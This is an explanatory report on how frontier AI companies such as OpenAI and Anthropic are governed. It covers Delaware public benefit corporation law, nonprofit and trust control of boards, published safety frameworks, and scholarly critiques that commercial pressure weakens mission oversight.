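# Governance structures of frontier AI labs and critiques of their safety commitments

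## Who controls an AI company, and what the companies have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Leaders at several of these companies have warned that the technology could cause catastrophes, yet they are racing one another to develop it. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual legal structures whose stated purpose is to stop profit from overriding safety. All five have published policies on the dangers they test for and how they will respond to them.

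Whether any of this constrains the companies depends partly on corporate governance, the rules that determine who can appoint, dismiss and overrule whom.

### The ordinary Delaware company

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever they do business, and Delaware law then governs their internal affairs. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which manages the company or oversees the people who do, and hires and fires the chief executive. Shareholders have no right to run the business themselves, though many people assume they do, according to Open Casebook, a law-school teaching text. They vote on directors and a few major transactions, and if they dislike the board's decisions, their main remedy is to replace the board. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of votes can normally remove any director, with or without cause.

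The same chapter also allows very different arrangements, including ones in which people who own almost none of a company choose its directors. A company's charter (its certificate of incorporation, which fixes share classes, voting rights and the company's purpose) can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. The charter can also move powers from the board to somebody else.

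Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, divides these into loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company rather than for oneself, and it rules out breaking the law to make money. Care means becoming properly informed before deciding. Courts intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence. Under the "business judgment rule", they will not second-guess a decision that directors without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

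Delaware courts have held that directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for shareholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) adds that other people's interests count only as a means to that end. But a board that delays a risky product can argue that it is protecting the company's reputation or avoiding lawsuits, and the business judgment rule gives a court little reason to question that argument.

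The duty is strictest when a company sells control of itself. Under a 1986 ruling known as *Revlon*, directors must then seek the best price reasonably available. In an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He argued that the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate.

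Directors also depend on the managers they supervise for most of what they know about the company, and the Delaware Code protects directors who rely on that information in good faith. The power to dismiss a chief executive is less useful to a board that learns of a problem late or hears only the chief executive's account of it.

### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit it must promote. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term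 good. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

The statute attaches no weights to the three interests, so a board balances them if it gives up a billion dollars of revenue to hold back a dangerous model, and probably also if it releases the model after a careful discussion.

Few people can challenge the result. Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balancing duty. If the company trades on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. OpenAI valued its nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Plaintiffs would therefore have needed about $10 billion of stock, compared with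 $2 million if OpenAI had been listed. In either case, plaintiffs must be shareholders, who have the most to gain from profit. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to people the company might harm, or to anyone else with an interest in the public benefit.

Even if a plaintiff meets that requirement, a director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director conflicted. The company must report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. The board also chooses the standards by which it measures itself. The chapter sets no special vote for giving up public benefit status, so an ordinary charter amendment, approved by the board and a majority of the votes, is enough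 unless the company's charter makes it harder.

For thirteen years no court ruled on what directors of a PBC owe to anyone. The first decision came on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a student-loan company, was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a rescue by two existing lenders that would raise their joint stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not tried hard enough to get a better price. The judge dismissed the claims, holding that the *Revlon* duty to get the best price does not apply to a PBC because it contradicts the duty to balance. Greco and Guarnera point out that the plaintiffs had conceded the committee was independent and had attacked only its handling of the shareholders' financial interests. The court left open whether a sale of control might call for closer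 scrutiny in another case.

Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, a law firm that is also Anthropic's counsel, concluded that an informed and disinterested board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) should have "significant protection and flexibility". That seems right. The ruling protects directors who turn down money for the sake of the mission, but it would equally protect directors who put money ahead of the mission, provided they had no personal conflict and informed themselves before deciding. The PBC form therefore allows a board to put safety first, but almost nobody can force a reluctant board to do so.

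Public benefit corporations (PBCs) have little track record at the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to. The examples ABC News lists, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than either AI company.

### Changing who picks the directors

Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes what goals directors may pursue, but not who appoints them. If profit-minded shareholders choose the board, they can pick directors who will favor profit over the public benefit. The remaining departures from ordinary corporate governance concern how directors are appointed.

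One arrangement is control by a nonprofit, which has no owners expecting a return. Its directors must serve its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can act against them if they stray from it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights, not from the size of the Foundation's stake.

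The attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed conditions before allowing the October 2025 recapitalisation that gave OpenAI its present form and replaced capped profits with ordinary shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the nonprofit keeps control. Delaware's attorney general is to receive advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Another condition, which goes beyond anything in the PBC statute, requires directors of the commercial company to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when making safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important concession the two officials obtained.

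Under this arrangement, OpenAI has a public official who can hold it to its purpose, which most PBCs lack. How effective this oversight is depends on the official. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, doubts that state attorneys general have the resources or political will to police companies like OpenAI. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025), he proposes a federal charter for frontier companies instead.

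Anthropic uses a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and its trustees must use their powers to advance a stated aim. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe how they designed Anthropic's trust while working as the company's outside lawyers. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect directors but has almost no financial value. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

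Because the trust has no beneficiary who could complain, the trust agreement has to name someone who can enforce it. It names the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but not members of the public. The arrangement also lets a large enough majority of shareholders change or end the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust both give power over the company to "mission guardians", people who are supposed to have no financial stake, so that they can protect its purpose.

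Shares with unequal votes, which are older and far more common, let a founder keep control while owning a minority of the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares Anthropic's version with that of the New York Times, where a family trust has long used such shares to shield the newspaper from outside investors. At Anthropic, a single Class F share, owned by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits.

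Unequal voting rights can protect a company's mission, because investors cannot remove a founder who sacrifices earnings for it. But they also protect a founder who abandons the mission, so its protection depends on what whoever holds the votes wants, both now and in twenty years.

### What a frontier safety framework is

Governance structures determine who makes a company's decisions, and the companies' promises about those decisions are mostly in their frontier safety frameworks. A framework is a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for, such as help with building biological weapons. Typically, the company sets a capability threshold, tests models against it during development, and commits to stronger security or limits on release once a model crosses it.

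The framework also sets out who decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

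Anthropic published the first prominent safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made the first joint promise to publish such frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

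Unlike a contract, a safety framework has no other party who bargained for it and can sue when the company breaks it. The company also writes the framework, judges its own compliance and can change the terms, which it could not do with a law. Legislators have begun to make frameworks more like laws. California's SB 53 exposes a company to penalties for violating its own published safety plan, and these could run into millions of dollars, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor, since a company may choose and change its plan as long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. Because the state enforces whatever a company has written down, the law probably also makes precise promises riskier for companies than vague ones.

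### The five companies in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only public benefit corporations among the five. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and xAI belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

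| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who holds most votes | Listed | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit's control | OpenAI Foundation, every seat | No majority holder at the October 2025 recapitalisation (Microsoft about 27%, Foundation 26%) | No | Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust, four of seven seats; shareholders, the other three | The co-founders' company, 50.1% on general matters | Yes, since November 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
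| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders | Through Alphabet | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive | Yes | Frontier AI Framework (2025 title) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX's shareholders elect SpaceX's board | Elon Musk, founder and chief executive | Through SpaceX | Risk Management Framework (2025 title) |

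At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, founders can outvote everyone else, and no outside body has a formal right to defend a mission. OpenAI and Anthropic have such bodies, but the right to appoint directors gives them only indirect influence over decisions about a particular model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model.

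Experts disagree about whether any of these arrangements can make a company give up a large profit for safety. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly". Experts also disagree about whether the chief executive, the directors, a few unelected trustees or a government should decide when that point has come.

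## The companies' case for mission-bound corporate structures

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a company can compete at the frontier and still put its mission first, provided that people loyal to the mission choose its directors. Neither company sets out the whole argument in one place, but their announcements and filings together contain five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whether or not any particular company takes part.
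2. A safety-minded company at the frontier can improve safety research, other developers' habits and the law.
3. Staying at the frontier takes far more money than donors will give.
4. Investors will supply the money even to a company that limits their control.
5. A binding structure can hold the company to its mission when the mission and profit conflict.

If all five hold, people who worry about AI have a reason to build it themselves in a company of this kind rather than leave the frontier to others.

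### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

OpenAI has cited the existence of competitors to explain its own change of structure. In a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman wrote that capping investors' profits had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies".

This premise describes the industry accurately, since if any one of the five companies closed tomorrow, the other four would carry on. But the companies that rely on it helped make it true. OpenAI (2024) partly credited its own progress for the competition it faced, and presented this as a success because it showed OpenAI inspiring others. People who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, adding another competitor.

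"It is coming anyway" is therefore a better reason for a company to keep developing AI than to have started. The argument also doesn't account for speed, since a company that can't prevent a technology may still bring it forward by a year or two. Every developer can make the same excuse, and each would be correct that its own withdrawal changes little, even if all of them could slow down together under a common rule.

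### What a company at the frontier can change

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, it gave two reasons for building frontier models. The first was that effective safety research requires such models, which commercial success helps pay for. The second was that a company must be technically and commercially viable to encourage a "race to the top", in which rivals adopt one another's safety practices so as not to look worse. OpenAI makes a similar case, saying that releasing products taught it how much real-world safety differs from what it had expected in the lab.

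Frontier safety frameworks spread quickly after Anthropic published its own, which is good evidence that companies copy one another. But publishing a policy is easy, so we can't infer from this whether rivals would also copy a decision to delay a profitable model.

Influence over the law is easier to see. Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, on the condition that none of it go towards electing candidates. Explaining its support, Anthropic wrote that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Consistent with that claim, Anthropic (2026) called in a June policy framework for developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, and said transparency alone would not be sufficient. It also wanted states to keep full authority to legislate unless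 Congress passed a strong federal law.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was less impressed by a draft Anthropic bill that leaked that autumn. He thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have displaced so much state law that he did not consider it clearly better than passing nothing. The premise that a frontier company can shape the law is therefore probably true, but whether the company improves the law has to be judged bill by bill.

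How much a careful company can achieve also depends on how hard the technical problems are, a question that evidence about corporate structure cannot settle. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good if AI safety mainly needs competent people who care about it, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond what Anthropic's methods can solve.

### Why donations were not enough

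OpenAI's early finances illustrate the need for capital. As a nonprofit, it raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. It also received computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash it had raised. By May 2025, Altman was writing of a need for hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions.

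This is the best supported of the five premises, but OpenAI's reason for needing the money changed. In 2019 it wanted capital to build AGI at all. In 2025 Altman wanted capital to make OpenAI's services available to all of humanity, and complained that the company could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted to use. He called the service one of the most direct fulfilments of the mission he could imagine. Once selling more of the product counts as fulfilling the mission, a company has no obvious point at which it has enough capital, and it is hard to describe a case where growth and the mission conflict.

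### What investors will accept

OpenAI's 2019 structure put a nonprofit in control and capped what investors and employees could earn, with any remaining profit going to the nonprofit. OpenAI raised a little over $100 million on those terms, then $1 billion from Microsoft. By December 2024, it said that investors required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale of funding it now needed.

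Besides removing the caps, OpenAI's plan at that time would have had a public benefit corporation "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI also objected that the old structure did not let its board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. Four months later it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The October 2025 recapitalisation removed the caps as planned, and two months later SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University.

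So investors funded a company whose directors they could not choose, once they could keep an ordinary share of the profits. This suggests that investors give up votes more readily than returns, which is a narrower premise than the one the argument started with.

Even the voting rights may not be secure. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed in June said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement, should its structure get in the way of a listing at a reasonable valuation. Altman ruled out a listing this year, so this has not been tested. By contrast, investors have bought Anthropic's shares, after the cover of its prospectus described its governance as "novel" and set out the powers of the Trust and the founders. Fortune noted, however, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust's arrangement, so the earlier investors had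 not given up control permanently.

### Why OpenAI kept its nonprofit in charge

OpenAI has explained at length why it had to remove the profit caps, but has said much less about why the nonprofit should keep control. In his letter, Altman attributes the decision to keep it to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and gives no argument of principle. He had offered one in 2017, when he said "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", a remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* now quotes against OpenAI. Given the December 2024 plan, it is hard to believe that OpenAI would have kept nonprofit control without outside pressure.

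OpenAI's argument concerns money. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the Foundation's stake made it one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. The Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or technical defences against potential harms from AI. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years. OpenAI says the warrant aligns the Foundation's long-term incentives with the company's growth.

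The Foundation's stake gives its directors a reason to hesitate before halting a valuable product on safety grounds, which is an odd thing to want from a mission guardian. Taylor presents the stake purely as a strength. If the directors halted such a product, the charity they run would bear about a quarter of the resulting fall in the company's value and might lose the extra shares as well. They may do it anyway, since a charity can decide that its purpose matters more than its endowment.

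### Why Anthropic added a trust

Anthropic's explanation starts with externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what they pay or receive, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI to affect the public more than any earlier technology had, with effects ranging from better medicine to fundamental threats to humanity. Laws and social norms had not yet adapted to the technology.

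Anthropic argues that ordinary corporate governance makes this worse because shareholders elect directors, can sue them and often pay them in stock. Becoming a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public's interests but gives them no incentive to, and nobody outside the company can hold them to account. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", one that could choose directors but had no interest in the share price. This also means the mission does not depend entirely on the founders' goodwill or on their staying at the company.

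The trustees have no equity or share of profits and are paid only for their time and service. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, the Nobel-winning economist who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. He brings experience of running an independent institution under pressure, but AI safety expertise is less evident. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and the 2026 prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields. But when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said the four trustees had experience in global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

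Anthropic acknowledged that the Trust might not work, calling it an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. It phased in the trustees' power to appoint directors over several years. The shareholder majorities needed to override the trustees would rise over the same period, because Anthropic expected to have less need for corrections and more at stake. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but Anthropic's own case for the Trust still rested on a hypothesis about how directors would behave.

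### The evidence Anthropic offers

In October 2026 Anthropic published its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first annual account of how well it is serving its charter. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, wrote in the foreword, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith," and the report promises "concrete proof" of progress. Anthropic assesses itself under five headings, which describe the world it hopes for, not what it has already achieved.

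| Heading | What Anthropic would count as success |
|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm |
| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, which norms sustain and regulators enforce |
| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace |
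| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Unprecedented economic growth lets every person pursue a good life |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | Benefits reach people everywhere, and so do the opportunities |

Most of Amodei's examples are things people have done with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Security researchers used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses it to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, clinic records that a relief organisation had digitised with Claude showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

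These are real benefits, but an ordinary corporation selling the same model could report every one of them. To show that the structure matters, Anthropic would need examples of giving up revenue that a conventional board would have taken. Its heading on democracy makes this forgone revenue especially hard to count. If part of the public benefit is that democracies hold the lead in AI, an American company can record building stronger models faster as a benefit.

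Anthropic chose the headings in its report, defined success under each and wrote the assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust supplies two pages of closing commentary. Delaware law permits all of this, and Anthropic goes beyond its requirements by reporting annually and publicly, but no independent assessor evaluates the company's performance.

Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval, and its board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Anthropic made the fund a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that it could, for instance, give money directly to people as well as to nonprofits. According to ABC News, Anthropic's founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges, like the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, could do a great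 deal of good, but they don't limit which models the companies release.

### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for humanity. Not For Private Gain quotes this to argue that, under OpenAI's own founding documents, any wish to build AGI must come second to the charitable purpose. A critic can therefore agree that powerful AI is coming, that it costs hundreds of billions of dollars and that investors will pay, and still think OpenAI would serve its mission better by slowing down. The fact that building AGI requires so much capital is not a reason to build it. Mowshowitz instead argues that a company can be the best available alternative and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

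The argument is also in tension with itself, because a company must keep up with its rivals to have any influence, but a binding structure matters only when it makes the company give something up. Whenever it does, managers can object that the sacrifice would give the lead to a less careful rival. Kreps, the Cornell professor, raised a version of this worry in the Associated Press article that ABC News published, asking whether OpenAI and Anthropic would rethink their guardrails as less restricted Chinese open-source models caught up.

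Anthropic said that public benefit and commercial success usually go together, and that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees would focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders check new models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. But deciding whether to release a stronger model before a rival does is ordinary commercial strategy for an AI company, and it is also when a catastrophic risk would have to be caught. Anthropic did not say how the trustees would tell the two kinds of decision apart.

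## The criticism that commercial pressure defeats mission oversight

Corporate-law scholars most often object that mission guardians will do too little. The guardians may be sincere and their legal powers real, but on this view they will give way whenever the mission costs serious money, because the company cannot survive without people who want the profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this the "standard critique". They add that a company can pay managers for raising profits but has no comparable way to pay guardians for benefiting humanity, a goal too open-ended to measure. Guardians therefore have little personal incentive to start a fight. (Fried and Reiter themselves worry just as much that guardians will do too much.)

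### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. They explain it with a takeover in which a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by letting it pollute. A shareholder may prefer the company clean, but she knows her small holding will not decide the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for the pollution and sells. Directors who want to keep their seats anticipate this and let the company pollute before a bidder can take over. Hart and Zingales thought companies would drift even without a bidder, because directors wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Their remedies included unequal voting rights and boards like those of charitable foundations, which resemble the structures OpenAI and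 Anthropic later adopted.

The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the idea to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He argued that these companies need so much cash that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive".

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the larger threat came from indispensable staff and suppliers who also owned shares. OpenAI and Anthropic were then private companies without dispersed shareholders, so their defences against such shareholders addressed a minor threat.

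Anthropic's listing has since given it dispersed shareholders. But the founders' 50.1% of general votes should stop a hostile bidder, so Hart and Zingales's original mechanism probably does not apply there, though other commercial pressures do. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), Tallarita and Kevin Frazier discussed Anthropic's prospectus and, among other things, what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts starkly with profit.

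### The need for new money

Venture investors usually fund a startup in rounds, and their leverage grows as its cash runs down. If they refuse to fund the next round, outside investors take the refusal as a bad sign, which makes replacement money expensive. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that an investor could use this leverage to demand the early release of an unsafe product.

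Weiss uses an example to show that even a guardian who cares only about society would sometimes agree to release a product without a safety feature. The feature would raise the net value to society of a startup's only product by 10 but make the product somewhat less profitable. The startup's only investor threatens to cut off all funding unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the startup closes, the value to society is zero.

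| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Guardian's choice without pressure | Guardian's choice under pressure | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the startup close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian gives in because a product worth 5 is better than nothing. Weiss concludes that only a "fundamentalist" about safety would hold out, and that such a person would deprive society of useful products.

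The example predicts thinner safety margins on products that look worthwhile, but no row shows sincere guardians approving a product they believe to be harmful on balance. Thinner margins could still be dangerous, because a guardian has to estimate a product's value from information that managers largely control. If the true value is −5 and the managers' figures suggest 5, the guardian releases the product.

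The investor's threat also has to be believable. Closing the startup would destroy the investor's own stake, while the alternative is only a product that makes slightly less money. An investor protecting a reputation for toughness might go through with it, but many would be bluffing. A company with several willing investors could also ask another one.

Popular AI companies seem to be in that position. The law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) reports that founders hold the leverage in some AI financings, so investors accept weaker protections. For example, investors may be able to veto a sale of the company only if the sale would return less than an agreed multiple of their money. Weiss accepts that famous founders can dictate terms, but notes that OpenAI's investors grew more vocal about its structure as it needed more capital. Anthropic also still needs capital. According to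 The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), it is expected to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

The financing argument would look much weaker if a company short of cash accepted a smaller funding round or a lower share price to keep a safeguard that its investors wanted removed. Goodwin's evidence does less damage to the argument, because investors have lost power to founders rather than to mission guardians.

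### Founders who are hard to replace

A founder can threaten to leave. Investors often back a startup because of the people running it, and Weiss writes that they may be left owning an "empty shell" if a founder leaves early. Founders may also have the loyalty of staff and personal relationships that bring in customers and capital. A guardian with the legal power to dismiss such a founder may be unable to do so without wrecking the company.

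The main evidence for this criticism is Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, within a week of the board dismissing him, after nearly all the staff threatened to quit. This is strong evidence that a popular chief executive can defeat a board. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and the precise dynamics remain contested, according to Stokel-Walker. The staff were objecting to an unexplained dismissal, and they might have accepted a product delay.

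Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). If the trustees came to disagree, they would have to explain why a company that sold its shares on this description now needed different leaders.

In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder" for a crisis like OpenAI's to happen. That could mean the trustees would handle a dispute better than OpenAI's board did or, as critics would expect, that they would be less likely to start one.

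Founders and senior leaders can sometimes be replaced, though. Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president for research, and Anthropic's other co-founders all left OpenAI, and the company still released ChatGPT in 2022. The effect of a leader's departure seems to depend on whether the rest of the staff would follow.

### Employees as superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" when they hold valuable stakes in a company that depends on them. A superstakeholder who dislikes a decision can stop the work, which an ordinary shareholder can't do by selling or complaining.

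Startups create superstakeholders by paying scarce researchers partly in shares, because they cannot afford to pay them entirely in cash. Employees who receive only a salary tend to want a stable employer, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Shares give them a large reward for success. AI researchers also have less to fear from failure than most workers, because other companies are eager to hire them.

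During the November 2023 crisis, many OpenAI employees stood to lose a great deal of money if Altman stayed away, because they had had few chances to sell their shares. Investors were pulling out of deals to buy those shares and considering marking the company's value down to zero. A share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier.

But the chapter concedes that it "can only speculate" about what happened, and the employees could also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or fear that OpenAI would collapse. Comparing who signed with who owned shares would help separate these motives. If recent recruits with almost no equity signed as readily as people with millions of dollars at stake, share ownership would explain little of the revolt.

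The chapter considers two remedies:

- **Pay linked to safety.** Employees would receive more shares after about three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if accidents occurred. Somebody would have to measure safety, and whoever did so would gain great influence over pay. The chapter suggests an outside referee like Anthropic's Trust. Some harms might also appear long after the shares had been handed over.
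- **Debt with social conditions.** A company could issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. It could then use the proceeds to pay staff in cash. Abandoning the mission would cost existing shareholders money, so they would have a reason to defend it.

Too few investors are willing to lend on the terms the second remedy requires, so it seems unlikely to work for companies that need hundreds of billions of dollars.

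### Directors without backing

Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, object to combining a profit-seeking company with a public-interest overseer. They argue that such hybrids inherit the weaknesses of both forms and the strengths of neither, which they call "dual incoherence". In their view, OpenAI lacks both the discipline that shareholders and the threat of takeover impose on an ordinary company and the discipline that a traditional charity gets from a mission others can enforce and a board independent of commercial interests.

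*Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the argument, also describes "fiduciary fragmentation". Directors appointed to represent the public have no shareholders behind them and no money or organisation of their own, while people aligned with investors run the business. The public-interest directors then make the company look responsible without constraining it.

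Besides Altman's return, Levine-Schnur and Ofir cite a November 2017 diary entry in which Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". They read it as a private admission that the two commitments were incompatible. But the entry predates OpenAI's capped-profit company, which was created in 2019, so it shows a founder's doubts about remaining a nonprofit and cannot show how directors behave in a hybrid.

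The claim about shareholder backing also needs qualifying, because investors cannot simply vote out the directors whom OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust choose. But these directors cannot replace what investors or staff might withdraw. They could not provide computing power if a supplier cut the company off, or a second team of engineers if the staff left.

Anthropic's trustees may also face lopsided legal incentives. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders, who can enforce the trust agreement, might sue trustees who harm the company. They would presumably not sue trustees who allowed something dangerous but profitable.

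Defenders of hybrids can point to companies that foundations own or control. Research reviewed in the chapter finds that these companies are relatively successful commercially. They do best when the foundation's directors see themselves as owners but keep some separation from the company's managers. The chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, will come to feel like owners. OpenAI has the opposite problem of too little separation, because the Foundation's board and the company's board overlap. *Strengthening Boards to Navigate the Intersection of Profit and Purpose*, by Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay, likewise argues that hybrids can succeed if they have effective boards.

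However, few of these companies face the same conflict. Fried and Reiter note that a mission-driven body controls the engineering company Bosch, but Bosch has no outside investors seeking a return. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk has such investors, but their interests fit closely with the mission of its controlling foundation. Success in those conditions is weak evidence that guardians could make investors give up a large profit.

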